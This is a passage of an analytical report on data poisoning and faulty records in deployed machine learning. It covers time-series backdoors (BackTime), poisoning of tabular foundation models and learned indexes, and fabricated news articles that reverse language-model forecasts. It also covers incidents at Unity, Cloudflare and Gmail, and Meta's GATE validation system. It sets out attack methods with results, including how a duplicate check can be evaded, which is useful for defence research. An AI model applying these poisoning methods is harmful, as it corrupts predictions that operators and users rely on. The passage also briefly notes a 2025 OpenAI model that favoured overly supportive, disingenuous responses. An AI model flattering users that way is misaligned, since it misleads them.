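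One experiment tested the attack on US natural gas prices from 2014, using a model with $d=5$ that forecast ten days ahead. One attacker wanted the forecast to peak at 0.15 above the average price on the fifth and tenth days, and another wanted dips of the same size. Each could only raise past prices, by 0.1 in total. The first attacker got very close to the best result the model could produce. The second largely achieved the later dip but not the earlier one. Raising past prices can lower a forecast when some weights are negative, so an operator can't infer an attacker's aim from whether past prices were raised or lowered.

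Across 1,000 randomly generated models, the best attack using chosen alterations also came much closer to its targets than a random attack did. The random attack tried 100 random alterations and kept the most effective, so it is a poor model of an accident.

*Optimal Attack Against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment* (Chen and Zhu, 2020) treats a longer attack as an optimal control problem. The attacker keeps altering the quantity the model observes so that successive forecasts follow a chosen path.

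The effect lasts longer if the operator also retrains on the altered series. To train an autoregressive model, a program cuts the series into rows, each with $d$ consecutive values as inputs and the next value as the outcome. *Attacking Data Transforming Learners at Training Time* (Alfeld, Vartanian and colleagues, 2019) points out that one altered value enters several rows. With $d=2$, a false quarterly profit is the outcome in one row and an input in two others.

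When a model predicts each value from the previous $d$ values, one bad value appears in up to $d+1$ training rows, so a small share of bad values can become a large share of bad rows. If a model looks back 24 hours and 1% of hourly values are bad at random, about 22% of its training rows contain at least one bad value. The share is lower if the bad values cluster.

### Planted patterns in a forecaster's history

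*BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a backdoor for neural networks that forecast many related series at once, such as the traffic at many points in a road network. The attacker inserts a short, small fluctuation (the trigger) into the training history, followed by the pattern that the network should learn to forecast. After training, the attacker must also insert the trigger into live data to make the network forecast that pattern.

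BackTime poisons the moments when an ordinary model forecasts badly, because a preliminary test showed that the attack works best then. A second neural network designs the triggers and keeps them small.

In the main experiments, the attacker poisoned 3% of timestamps in 30% of the variables, using a trigger of four time steps and a pattern of seven. The paper defines a poisoned timestamp as the point where the trigger ends and the pattern begins, so each one involves eleven altered steps. The attack could therefore have altered up to a third of the steps in the affected variables, or about a tenth of all values, though overlaps would reduce this.

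The table shows averages across three network designs. PEMS03, PEMS04 and PEMS08 contain traffic measurements, and ETTm1 contains electricity transformer measurements. Ordinary error is the average gap between forecasts and true values on inputs without the trigger. Distance from target is the average gap between forecasts and the attacker's pattern on inputs with the trigger, except in the "no poison" column, where the inputs were clean.

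| Dataset | Ordinary error, no poison | Ordinary error, BackTime | Distance from target, no poison | Distance from target, random triggers | Distance from target, BackTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 17.27 | 18.23 | 35.62 | 21.99 | 17.52 |
| PEMS04 | 24.34 | 22.60 | 46.82 | 30.01 | 26.17 |
| PEMS08 | 19.30 | 19.67 | 40.66 | 34.69 | 21.48 |
| Weather | 12.75 | 8.43 | 94.43 | 23.76 | 15.49 |
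| ETTm1 | 1.25 | 1.14 | 2.58 | 1.59 | 1.41 |

On the traffic data, the attack changed ordinary error by about 7% at most, so a test on clean data would not reveal it. On the weather data, ordinary error fell by a third, more likely because training was unstable than because the false records helped. The distance between the triggered forecasts and the attacker's target roughly halved on four datasets and fell by 84% on the weather data. This distance measures the attacker's control over the forecast, not forecast error, and the table does not show how far the triggered forecasts were from the truth.

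Triggers with a random shape produced 90% of BackTime's reduction on the weather data and 75% on PEMS03, but only 31% on PEMS08. The attacker still placed the chosen pattern after every random trigger, so the repeated pairing seems to matter more than the trigger's shape on most of these datasets. A fault could in principle create a similar pairing. If a failing sensor always flickers before it gets stuck at one value, a network might learn to forecast the stuck value after any flicker.

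Lin and colleagues also ran two anomaly detectors on the poisoned training data. Both did little better than guessing at which stretches were false.

### Chosen and random keys in a learned index

A database often stores records in order of a key, such as a customer number, and uses an index to find a given key quickly. A learned index uses regression to fit a line that predicts a key's position in the sorted list. The database starts at the predicted position and searches outwards in growing steps, so a bad prediction slows the search but does not produce a wrong answer.

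Inserting a key shifts every later key by one position, so one bad record changes the positions the model must predict for many good ones. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* gives an example with the keys 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39. The most damaging key to add is 12, which by the paper's formula raises the mean squared error of the predicted positions from 0.13 to 0.30. Adding 25 instead would lower the error to 0.07.

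The difference comes from spacing, because a straight line fits well when keys are evenly spaced. Adding 12 further crowds a dense part of the list, while adding 25 helps fill the widest gap. The paper proves that the most damaging single key always lies directly next to an existing one.

In the timing experiment, a single regression covered 1,000 keys spread over a range of 100,000. When the attacker added 200 chosen keys, 20% of the original number, the average lookup took up to 1.6 times as long. Adding 200 random keys barely changed the lookup time. This attacker knew every key in the database.

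The errors grew much more than the lookup times. In other tests, adding 4% chosen keys raised the mean squared error by up to ten times, which puts predicted positions about three times as far off. The search doubles its step each time, so it needs only one or two more steps to cover the extra distance. A full learned index combines many small regressions, so a whole database query could slow down by a factor other than 1.6.

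Random keys from the normal range are a mild kind of accident. The paper excludes keys below the smallest existing key or above the largest, because a simple outlier check would remove them, but a fault can easily produce an out-of-range key. Suppose the database in the example receives a second copy of key 39 in the wrong unit, as 39,000. The fitted line flattens, as it did with the file size logged in megabytes, and the mean squared error rises to about 3.5, more than ten times the error from the attacker's best key.

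A range check would stop a value of 39,000 but not one of 12. Attackers can gain a lot by choosing values that look normal, whereas faults that look normal often do little damage. Comparisons of attacker-chosen and random records therefore depend heavily on which records the operator has already filtered out.

### Tables that a model reads at prediction time

A bad key can affect searches in a learned index only after the index fits its line to the keys. Tabular foundation models don't have this delay. Their developers train them in advance, mostly on artificial tables, to predict a row's missing label from other labelled rows. An operator then supplies a new case and a table of past cases, called the context, and the model predicts the new case's label without further training. If the business keeps writing to that table, a new row can affect the next prediction.

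Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested how much one such row matters to two models, TabICL and TabPFN. The tests used 30 public datasets, on subjects including spam and credit, with numerical inputs and two possible labels. The contexts held between 432 and 2,400 rows.

The attack targeted 1,480 rows, each separately. For each target, it replaced one to five randomly chosen context rows with exact copies of the target row, but with the wrong label. The table shows how many previously correct predictions flipped.

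| Copies with the wrong label | TabICL | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 65% |
| 2 | 79% | 90% |
| 3 | 94% | 97% |
| 5 | 99% | 99% |

One row is only 0.04% of the largest contexts. Correctly labeled copies flipped only one prediction in the whole experiment, so the false label caused the damage, not the duplication. Alparslan found that predictions for other rows hardly changed. Their AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random case from one class above a random case from the other, moved by at most 0.001 on average, so monitoring overall performance would again miss the attack.

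Conventional models can be just as vulnerable. Alparslan trained three of them on contexts with one wrong copy, which flipped 98.7% of correct predictions for a random forest, 52% for CatBoost and 1.8% for logistic regression. Random forests and CatBoost combine many decision trees, while logistic regression fits one weight per input.

The structure of a random forest probably explains its result. With common default settings, each tree trains on a random sample that has about a 63% chance of including any given row, and the tree keeps splitting the data until each group contains only one label. In a tree trained on the mislabeled copy, the target row lands in the same group as the copy and gets the same wrong label. Most trees trained on the copy, so the majority vote is wrong too. In logistic regression, one row among 2,400 usually has little influence on the fitted model.

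These rates can't be used to rank the five models in general, because Alparslan chose datasets on which the two foundation models performed well and used default settings. The effect also varied greatly between datasets. For both foundation models, one wrong copy flipped every prediction on a dataset of brain recordings and none on a dataset of pulsars.

TabPFN's output is a weighted vote among the labels in the context, so the weights behind a prediction are visible, which is rare. When one wrong copy flipped a prediction, that copy held on average only 31% of the weight. Genuine rows with the same label made up the rest of the majority, and their share rose from 11% without the attack to 45% with it.

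The bad copy changed the weights of the good records, which cannot happen in a plain weighted average, so the prediction's contamination fraction of 31% understates the copy's influence. Three copies together held 72% of the weight, usually enough to determine the prediction by themselves.

Correctly labelled duplicates of a target protect it strongly. For 17 of the targets, the context contained at least one such duplicate, and adding one copy with the wrong label never flipped the prediction. Adding five wrong copies succeeded only against targets with three or fewer correct duplicates. If the job service used such a model to predict whether a job would finish within an hour, a job that had run many times with identical inputs would be hard to attack, and a new kind of job would be much easier.

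Alparslan considers the timing the main new risk. Someone who records past cases and also submits an application could add a copy of that application with the desired outcome, then delete the copy after the prediction. Engineers can often inspect the stored training data after a nightly retraining, but a live table keeps no trace of the deleted row unless the operator logs the context of each prediction.

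Checking for exact duplicates of the new case before every prediction caught every false copy in these experiments, but it also flagged 2% of ordinary test rows. An attacker could evade the check by slightly changing one input. Alparslan tested only exact copies, so his results do not show how often a near copy would work.

### A fabricated news article

Forecasting systems based on language models can put even more weight on a fresh record. These systems search for news about a question, add the articles to the model's input, and ask the model for a forecast. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) wrote one article for each question, with the help of a separate model, describing an invented event that favoured one answer.

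In one test, the false article came first among five passages. It reversed 82% of the opposing forecasts on questions about stock returns and 74% on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Some of these reversals were due to chance, since rerunning the stock forecasts without the article reversed 17% of them. The article's content mattered more than the presence of a new document: a false article changed the decision (up, down or no call) in 64% of stock forecasts, compared with 22% for a genuine article in the same position.

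The attack has less effect when a system has to find the article itself. A simple forecaster that searched once found it in 17% of runs. Zhang and Stadie also rebuilt two leading commercial systems from published descriptions, and these searched so often that they found it in about 90% of runs. The rebuilt systems reversed 33% and 41% of the stock forecasts that had opposed the attacker's preferred answer. The simple forecaster also reversed 33%, but mostly through chance variation. Average accuracy barely changed, because the attacker's preferred answer was sometimes right.

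*The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) found similar behaviour in smaller, openly available models that searched an archive of 17.4 million articles. One false article moved 56% of forecasts from "no" to "yes", while five balanced articles on the same subjects moved 30%. When each question had five false articles, labelling them with the name of a major news agency rather than an obscure website made almost no difference.

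## Incidents and engineers' accounts from deployed systems

The researchers in these experiments knew which records were bad because they had planted them. When a deployed predictor goes wrong, the company running it has to identify the bad records itself, often while losing money, and then decide how much to disclose. Most of the public evidence therefore comes from companies' reports about themselves.

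### Unity's advertising models in 2022

Unity sells software for making video games and places advertisements inside them. In May 2022 its chief executive, John Riccitiello, gave investors two reasons why its advertising business had slowed sharply in February and March after a strong January (Unity, *Q1 2022 Prepared Remarks*, 2022). A fault in the company's platform had reduced the accuracy of Audience Pinpointer, a tool that targets advertisements using predictions about players. Unity had also "lost the value of a portion of our data training", partly because it had taken in bad data from a large customer.

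Riccitiello blamed the platform fault for Pinpointer's loss of accuracy. He did not say that the customer's data had corrupted Pinpointer, and he did not name the models that had learned from that data. He also didn't say what was wrong with the data, how much of it there was or how long it went unnoticed, so nobody can work out the contamination fraction from his remarks.

Unity estimated the cost at about $110 million in 2022, or about 7% of the top of its original revenue forecast, and expected no effect in 2023. The estimate covers both faults, the slow recovery from them, and the delays to several new products caused by moving engineers to the repairs. Unity did not separate these items, so the cost of the bad data alone is unknown.

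Unity's chief financial officer, Luis Visoso, expected roughly 60% of the loss (about $66 million) in the second quarter, 30% (about $33 million) in the third and 10% (about $11 million) in the fourth. These add up to the full estimate, so it apparently excludes any losses from February and March.

In an exponentially weighted average, a bad record's influence fades as correct records arrive. Unity expected a slower recovery, in which it would rebuild the data, train and improve the models, and then wait for customers to use its advertising service more, so revenue would stay low for some time after the predictions improved.

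The $110 million was a forecast, and later results give only a rough check on it. Unity (2022) reported revenue of $297.0 million in the second quarter, up 9% on the year before, and $322.9 million in the third, up 13%. The original plan assumed fairly even growth of up to 36%. Revenue fell short of 36% growth by about $74 million in the second quarter and $66 million in the third. The second-quarter gap is close to Visoso's forecast for that quarter, but the third-quarter gap is twice the forecast. These totals cover all of Unity's businesses and reflect other market conditions, so the extra shortfall may have nothing to do with the data.

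The incident almost certainly happened, since executives can face legal penalties for misleading investors. Riccitiello's explanation for the slowdown is less certain. He called the problem "self-inflicted" and temporary, in an otherwise healthy market, which is more reassuring to investors than a lasting loss of competitiveness. He may well have been right, but he had a reason to attribute as much of the slowdown as possible to faults that Unity could repair.

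### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for many websites. One of its machine learning models scores each request to indicate whether a person or an automated program (a bot) sent it, and customers can block requests by score. The model relies on a file listing its features, the traits of a request that it uses as inputs. A database query rebuilds this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends the new version to every machine in its network so that it can respond quickly to new kinds of bots.

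According to Cloudflare (2025), its engineers changed the database's permissions at 11:05 UTC that day. The query retrieved the columns of a particular table without specifying a database. It had access to only one database before the change, but afterwards it also had access to a second, which held the underlying tables, so it returned duplicate rows.

The file normally listed about 60 features, and the software that used it had room for 200. The new file exceeded that limit. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, which would make only about 120 features, and does not explain the difference.

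The main harm came from the size limit rather than from changed predictions. Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of its proxy, the program that passes requests on to websites. When the new proxy loaded the oversized file, the check on the number of features produced an error that the code did not handle. The proxy crashed before the bot model could score requests, and visitors to the affected websites saw error pages.

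The older proxy kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots would have turned away many real visitors, while customers who didn't use them noticed nothing. These zeros are the closest the incident came to a wrong prediction, but because every request got the same score, they look more like a default value after a failure than the model's response to duplicated inputs.

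This case shows how quickly an automatic pipeline can spread a faulty file when nothing stops it at the source. The size limit acted as a crude data check and correctly rejected the file, but the new proxy then crashed when it could have kept using the previous one. The case provides no evidence about how far bad records can move a trained predictor, because no model was retrained on the file.

The fault was also hard to diagnose. At first the permissions change had reached only part of the database, so each five-minute run could produce either a good or a bad file, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, happened to go down at the same time. At 14:24 the engineers stopped the system from producing new files, and by 14:30 they had sent out an earlier, correct one. The main disruption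 had lasted about three hours.

Cloudflare's account is unusually well documented and includes a timeline, the faulty query and the error message. Outside measurements in ThousandEyes' *cloudflare outage analysis* agree with it, showing error pages that lacked the components the proxy normally adds after reading the bot settings. Cloudflare is still the only source for what happened inside the database.

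### Outages in a Google pipeline

A review of many outages can show which causes are common, which a single incident cannot. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) reviewed the outages of one of Google's largest and oldest continuously running machine learning pipelines, drawing on almost 15 years of experience. They classified the causes by whether they were specific to machine learning and by whether they came from spreading the work over many machines. Most of the outages had causes that were not specific to machine learning.

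The counts come from other sources. *data distribution shifts and monitoring* (2022), a set of lecture notes for a Stanford course, reports that 60 of 96 failures had causes not directly related to machine learning, which leaves 36, or 37.5%. McGlohon (2021), also an engineer at Google, describes the same review in *Demystifying ML in Production* and puts the share "inherent to ML" at 30%, which would be about 29 of the 96. The two figures may differ because one uses a stricter definition, so "about a third" is probably as precise as the evidence allows.

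Neither of the published percentages measures the share of failures that bad records caused. Among the failures unrelated to machine learning, the lecture notes mention pipelines that joined data from several sources incorrectly. A faulty join can attach one customer's durations to another customer's jobs, and every record it produces is then bad. The notes' general list of problems specific to machine learning also includes poorly chosen training settings, which involve no bad records.

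The review also covers only failures serious enough that someone wrote a postmortem, an engineers' report on what went wrong. If a job service's estimates for one small customer ran 10 minutes too high for a week, probably nobody would write one.

The lecture notes also attribute a large share of what looks like drift on monitoring screens to internal errors, such as bugs in the data pipeline, missing values that a program filled in wrongly, or the wrong version of a model, though they give no figure. If they are right, this matters for any model that favours recent data, because an operator who responds to apparent drift by retraining on the newest data will sometimes be training on faulty data.

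### Routine errors, alerts and reversals

Some bad records are too routine to be treated as incidents. Engineers who build a system to predict ad clicks must decide how long it waits before logging that a user did not click. The lecture notes cite a 2021 study by Twitter's advertising team, which found that most clicks came within five minutes but some came hours later. If the system waits only a few minutes, it logs the late clicks as non-clicks, and the model learns to predict too few clicks, however much data it has. A longer wait makes the records more accurate but delays the model's response to drift.

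Engineers manually do much of the work of keeping bad data out of predictions. The 18 people Shankar and colleagues interviewed took turns on call and relied on manual rules to keep their pipelines working. The researchers had expected the opposite, that deployment would need less human attention than the earlier stages of data science, which previous research had found to be slow and manual.

*Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) appears to be an earlier account of the same interviews, so it does not count as independent confirmation. It adds that engineers reverted to earlier model versions when something failed, and built elaborate rules to keep incorrect outputs from reaching users. It also describes a conflict between fixing a bug quickly and documenting every change to the pipeline. Skipping the documentation makes it harder to find out later which models were trained on the faulty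 data. Eighteen interviews cannot show how common these practices are across the industry.

Alerts on prediction quality are harder to set up than alerts on crashes. Murphy and Underwood, in *Unsolved Problems in MLOps* (2025), explain that an alert needs a measure of quality and a threshold that stays valid over time, and that both are difficult to find for a machine learning system. Operators can monitor the machines instead, but this does not detect a model that returns wrong answers promptly. In a 2024 survey that Murphy and Underwood cite, half of the responding practitioners did not monitor their models' performance in production. Underwood, in *ML Outage Fable* (2021), observed that many incidents are first discovered in public because model quality is so hard to monitor.

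Much of Murphy and Underwood's argument concerns language models, whose answers have no simple correct value to compare against. Predicted job durations are easier to check because the log records how long each finished job took, unless the fault has corrupted the log too.

Repairing a model also differs from repairing ordinary software, where engineers can usually correct the code and release a new version. Murphy and Underwood point out that the program that runs a model is often a thin layer around it, so releasing a new version of that program does not fix the model. Building a new model can take months and cost millions of dollars for the largest models. Meta's LEAP trains a new model every night, so the main difficulty for such a system is finding clean training data.

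Murphy and Underwood also discuss a 2025 OpenAI release that favoured responses the company called "overly supportive, but disingenuous". One of several causes was user feedback that approved of the model's behaviour in the short term. That feedback may have accurately recorded what users liked at the time. If so, a data check would have found no bad records, and OpenAI's mistake was choosing to learn from that kind of feedback.

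### Deliberate attempts on deployed classifiers

Gmail users can mark a message in their spam folder as not spam, and Google's filter learns from these reports. Bursztein (2018), who worked on Google's defences against abuse, writes in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report massive amounts of spam as legitimate mail. They do this so that the filter will let similar messages through. Google saw at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

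This is the best supported of the deliberate cases, because the account comes from inside the company under attack and refers to a specific period. But Bursztein counts attempts and does not report whether any of them made the filter worse. His count also can't include attempts Google failed to recognise.

His second example is from 2017, when users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's mobile app to lower its rank in Google's and Apple's app stores. Again he does not report the outcome. It is also unclear whether the stores used a learned model or a simple formula to turn those ratings into a rank.

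The evidence for poisoning is weaker in a case involving VirusTotal, a website where people submit suspicious files for antivirus programs to examine. MITRE, a US research organisation, includes the case in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Many of the samples had arrived through VirusTotal within a short time. *VirusTotal Poisoning*, PromptRiskDB's copy of the ATLAS entry, labels the case an incident and lists the attacker as unknown.

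AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, describes a case in which someone used metame, a program that rewrites the code of other programs, to turn one file into many variants. Detection tools assigned some of the variants to a ransomware family even though they did not run. AVID classifies the case as poisoning of incoming data.

This evidence shows that someone flooded a shared data source with altered files, but not that any model became worse by learning from them. A detector trained before the flood might have flagged the same variants because they shared code with real ransomware. To establish poisoning, a researcher would have to compare a detector's decisions before and after it learned from the variants, for example by checking whether it had begun to flag harmless programs. The motive is also uncertain, since a criminal testing which changes evade detection might submit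 the same files. PromptRiskDB and AVID both repeat the McAfee team's observations, so they count as one source.

A more recent case has even weaker support. The security company Trend Micro submitted it to ATLAS and describes it as based on a real data-poisoning attack against an AI model hosted in the cloud. The company sells protection against such attacks, so the claim needs independent confirmation. Trend Micro also reports finding 1,453 AI models with exploitable weaknesses in online software registries, but this count does not show how many were attacked.

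### Why the cases do not yield a rate

These accounts show that bad data reaches production models and can contribute to large losses. Counting the published cases would not show how often this happens, because companies disclose incidents selectively.

Unity had to explain a fall in growth to its investors, but it did not repeat the explanation everywhere. In the press release for the same results, *Company delivered record quarter with $320 million in revenue* (2022), Riccitiello mentions "slower growth in Operate", the division that includes advertising, but not bad data. Cloudflare could hardly have kept quiet about an outage that so many people saw. Google's engineers published the totals of their review but did not describe all 96 failures. Underwood's *Nothing to Recommend It* (2021) presents an outage as a "fable" in which the cause is unclear and even the order of events is uncertain.

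Small errors are the least likely to become public. A company may never notice errors that affect only a few customers at a time, particularly if, like half of those surveyed, it does not monitor its models. Even if it notices them, it has little reason to disclose them.

Neither the abstract of the Google review nor the later accounts of it give the number of models the pipeline produced, so they don't provide enough information to calculate a failure rate per model. Ninety-six failures in 15 years is about six a year. If the pipeline had produced a new model every day, that would be one failure for every 57 models. If it had produced one every hour, it would be one for every 1,400 or so.

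The engineers' evidence also comes from only a few people. Underwood co-wrote the outage review and the 2025 article and gave the talk about the fable. He and McGlohon were both at Google when they gave their talks. Google's pipelines are larger than most, so its engineers may catch faults that a smaller company would miss, or face some that it would never have.

It is also uncertain whether faults outnumber attacks. The most expensive case here began with faults, but spammers attacked Gmail's filter repeatedly within a few months. The balance probably depends on what an attacker could gain. Spammers profit when a filter lets more spam through, but few outsiders would profit from making a job service overestimate a stranger's running times.

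## Trials of data checks that run before retraining

Many operators use data validation, which means automatically checking new records before a model learns from them. A failed check can block retraining or raise an alert. Unlike Cloudflare's new proxy, a retraining loop has an easy fallback, because the old model can stay in use.

### Stale models and broken models

Each blocked retraining leaves the old model in use, and that model gets worse with age. Shankar and colleagues, who built Meta's validation system, describe a choice between stale models, if the system blocks too often, and broken models, if it blocks too rarely.

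Let $S$ be the cost of using the old model for another day, $B$ the cost of releasing a model trained on a bad batch, and $q$ the probability that today's batch is bad. Blocking costs $S$ either way, while retraining costs $B$ with probability $q$. Blocking is therefore cheaper on average when

$$q > \frac{S}{B}.$$

The frozen click model in the advertising experiment lost about 0.05 percentage points of its advantage per day. If a broken model would lose 5 points, the operator should block any batch with more than a 1% chance of being bad, even if that means 99 false alarms for every bad batch caught.

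This calculation leaves out the engineers who investigate the alerts. At Meta, the engineer on call has to find out what is wrong after each alert, and nobody will keep doing that if 99 in 100 alerts are false. Operators therefore judge a check by its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, and its recall, the share of bad batches that it catches. Suppose five of a month's 30 batches are bad, and the check flags eight batches, four of them bad. Its precision is 4/8, or 50%, and its recall is 4/5, or 80%. A lower alert threshold might catch the fifth bad batch but raise 15 alerts in all, which would lift recall to 100% and cut precision to 33%.

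### Rules for single records and alerts on whole batches

The simplest check compares each record with a schema, a list of the fields a record must contain and the values each may take. The job service's schema might require every duration to be a number between zero and 30 days. That rule would catch a logged value of −1 but miss a 40-minute job logged as 2,400 minutes (40 hours), which is well under the limit. The limit has to be high because some real jobs run for weeks.

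Meta already had schema checks when Shankar and colleagues began their work, but the researchers write that most pipelines with such checks still have many data faults. The rules were also hard to maintain because engineers had to write them for thousands of features, often ones created by people who had since left the team.

A second kind of check computes statistics over a whole batch. Meta first encouraged its engineers to monitor completeness, the share of a feature's values that are not blank. If a feature's completeness fell by more than 30%, the engineer on call got a notification. False alarms were so frequent that engineers silenced the notifications. Some improved the alerts' precision by adjusting the threshold by hand, but this took months and the best threshold differed between datasets, so they eventually abandoned the method. Shankar and colleagues cite a 2021 case study of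 another industrial project in which most engineering teams also ignored such alerts.

The number of features makes false alarms almost unavoidable. If each of 20,000 features has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of a harmless 30% drop, the engineer gets two false alarms a day on average.

Checks can also compare the full distribution of a feature's values with the usual one. Meta's team tried the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two distributions, and the Wasserstein distance, which adds up all the gaps. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave many false alarms. Shankar and colleagues explain that a few outliers, say 1% of the values, can make the largest gap very wide while barely affecting the model. This explanation fits a test that compares the values at each percentile, as Meta's version seems to have done. The standard test compares cumulative shares, so changing 1%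 of the values moves its result by at most 0.01.

### Comparison with many past batches

People use Instagram differently at weekends, and ad clicks jump on shopping days such as Black Friday. A check that compares Monday's data only with Sunday's may raise an alarm every Monday. If it compares Monday's data with all past data pooled, it misses the weekly pattern.

Meta's solution was to store a short summary of each day's data and compare a new day with many earlier days separately. For a statistic $Q$, such as a feature's mean, the system computes

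$$z = \frac{Q_t - \text{mean}(Q_{t-1},\dots,Q_{t-7})}{\text{standard deviation}(Q_{t-1},\dots,Q_{t-7})}.$$

The mean and standard deviation exclude the day being tested, so the small-sample limit on z-scores does not apply. However, one bad day can still cause the check to miss the next. Suppose a feature's completeness is 98% on six days and 48% on the seventh. The mean is then 90.9% and the standard deviation 18.9 points. If completeness falls to 60% the next day, the z-score is only −1.6, well short of the usual threshold of three.

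### How GATE works

Statistics of this kind still gave Meta too many false alarms when engineers required high recall, so the team designed a system called GATE. It works in four steps:

1. For every feature and day, it computes six statistics: completeness, mean, standard deviation, the number of distinct values, the share of the most common value, and the Wasserstein distance from the previous day.
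2. It turns each statistic into a z-score relative to recent days.
3. It sorts the features into groups whose summaries rise and fall together, using about a month of history, and averages the size of the z-scores within each group.
4. It measures how far the day's group averages lie from those of the most similar earlier days, leaving out days with known failures, and raises an alert if the distance is unusually large.

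Of GATE's steps, grouping correlated features does the most to reduce false alarms. A team may have separate features for whether someone watched a video for one, two or five seconds, and these all shift together when viewing habits change. GATE counts this as one shift. Using daily summaries also keeps the computation for grouping manageable, because a single day's raw data can run to several petabytes.

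Averaging can hide a fault in a single feature, a drawback that Shankar and colleagues do not discuss, although they write that a bug typically breaks only one feature. If one feature in a group of 50 has a z-score of 15 and the others have a typical size of 0.8, the group average rises only from 0.8 to about 1.1. Missing the fault may be acceptable when the other 49 features carry much of the same information, since the model can then tolerate the loss of one.

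### The Instagram case study

Shankar and colleagues tested GATE on two datasets from Instagram, each with about a month of data from summer 2022 and more than 20,000 features. The models predicted whether a user would click on recommended media. A day counted as a failure if the model's loss rose too far above its seven-day average, if its predicted probabilities no longer matched the actual click rate, or if clicks fell too far below their seven-day average. They repeated the test with three sets of thresholds, which defined failures ranging from mild to severe.

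The main baseline was a 2021 method by Redyuk and colleagues, which also compares each day's statistics with those of similar earlier days. It gives every feature equal weight and does not adjust the statistics for their recent history. The main measure was precision at the alert threshold that gives 90% recall. Average precision, in the last row of the table, combines the results for all thresholds.

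| | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Share of days with a failure | 17% to 33% | 44% to 59% |
| Precision at 90% recall, compared with the baseline | 2.9 times | 1.3 times |
| Average precision, compared with the baseline | 2.3 times | 0.9 times |

The paper reports a 2.1-fold improvement, which is the mean of 2.9 on the first dataset and 1.3 on the second. The gain on the second dataset was smaller partly because an alert on every day would already have been correct 44% to 59% of the time, so even a perfect system could have improved on that by a factor of only 1.7 to 2.3.

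GATE also beat the team's simpler methods, which tracked completeness, z-scores or the Wasserstein distance without grouping the features. On the first dataset, GATE had about twice their precision for the two milder failure definitions. The Wasserstein test matched GATE for severe failures, which disturb whole distributions, but was far slower. GATE took about five seconds to score a day's data, or 50 seconds including the grouping.

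The evidence is limited despite the 20,000 features, because each day counts as one test case. With about 30 days and a failure rate of 17%, the first dataset had about five severe failures, so 90% recall meant catching all five. One or two more false alarms would have changed the precision noticeably. Shankar and colleagues also designed the system they were testing.

The case study could also count a day as a failure when its records were accurate, for example if users clicked less for a while. An engineer confirmed that the days labelled as failures had real performance problems, but drift can also cause such problems. The case study therefore measures how well GATE predicts performance problems in the model, and only indirectly how well it detects bad records.

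In one case, engineers used GATE to investigate a drop in a model's performance. Several days of searching had not revealed the cause, since most of the model's roughly 10,000 features had at least one unusual statistic. Many of the features in the group GATE ranked as most unusual concerned audio, which suggested an audio bug. In the first week after installation, however, GATE's alerts were close to random because there were too few earlier days to compare with.

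### Four filters and an attacker who knows them

*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, by Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, examines filters that judge each record separately. Unlike the Instagram study, it includes an attacker who tries to get past the checks and knows exactly how they work. The learner is a logistic regression that takes a gradient step after every record the filter admits, and the attacker wants to move it to a particular target model.

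In this kind of model, a record labeled +1 moves the weights in the direction of its inputs, and a record labeled −1 moves them in the opposite direction. How well each filter protects the model therefore depends on which of these changes it still allows.

Suppose the job service predicts whether a job will be long or short from its file size, measured so that an average file is 0. Long jobs centre on +1 and short jobs on −1. An attacker wants the model to learn that large files mean short jobs. If the filter admits only records within 0.8 of the centre for their label, every admitted "long" job has a file size between 0.2 and 1.8, and every admitted "short" job between −1.8 and −0.2. All of these records fit the correct relationship, so no number of them can make the model learn the reverse. If the filter admits records within 1.2 of the centre, the attacker can label jobs of size −0.2 as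 long and add them until the model learns the reverse.

The four filters differ in which records they admit:

- **Input size.** This filter rejects records whose input vector is too long. It is always weak, because the attacker can push in any direction. Each poisoned record removes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to the target, so getting ten times closer takes only a constant number of extra records. Halving an already small limit roughly doubles the number needed, but also rejects more clean records.
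- **Independent labels.** The attacker supplies the inputs and someone else supplies the label, as when the job service times jobs with its own clock. This stops the attack if all correctly labelled records push away from the target, and does little if some small ones push towards it.
- **Distance from the class centre.** This filter rejects records too far from the average record with the same label. It can block the attack completely when the permitted distance is short, and fails when the distance is long enough to admit inputs near zero.
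- **Slab.** This filter measures distance only along the line that joins the two class centres. It has the same two regimes, but can be strict along that line without rejecting records that are unusual in other ways.

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri tested three of these checks on tumour records, film reviews and two sets of images. They left out the check that uses independent labels because they had no suitable way to generate the labels. In the first experiment, the attacker added 80 to 200 poisoned records at the end of the stream. The slab filter was the strongest check, and on some datasets it blocked every attack while keeping 70% to 80% of the clean records.

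In a more realistic experiment, the attacker knew only past records and could poison only preset positions, which made up a tenth of a stream of 400 or 1,000 records. The slab filter again did best on all four datasets, and it kept the error rate low even when a fifth of the stream was poisoned. The distance filter beat the input-size filter on every dataset except the film reviews. Errors were usually lowest when a filter kept 70% or 90% of the clean records. Stricter filters removed too much of the data the model needed to learn from.

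The difficulty of the task mattered as much as the filter. On the tumour data, which had nine inputs per record, clean records quickly undid the damage. On the film reviews, which had 100, attackers facing weak filters caused more than one error, on average, for each record they inserted.

The paper gives an extreme example with 10,000 inputs, of which each clean record uses only one. If the learner checks only input size, an attacker who adds one poisoned record for every ten clean ones will almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean records, because each poisoned record changes 1,000 inputs at once. In the job service, such a record would be one job belonging to 1,000 customers. A schema rule of one customer per job would reject it, so the attacker would have to target one customer at a time. He could then cause only about one error per poisoned record, according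 to the paper's proof for a single input. A simple rule can therefore protect the learner better than a sophisticated filter if it removes the poisoned records that would each cause the most errors.

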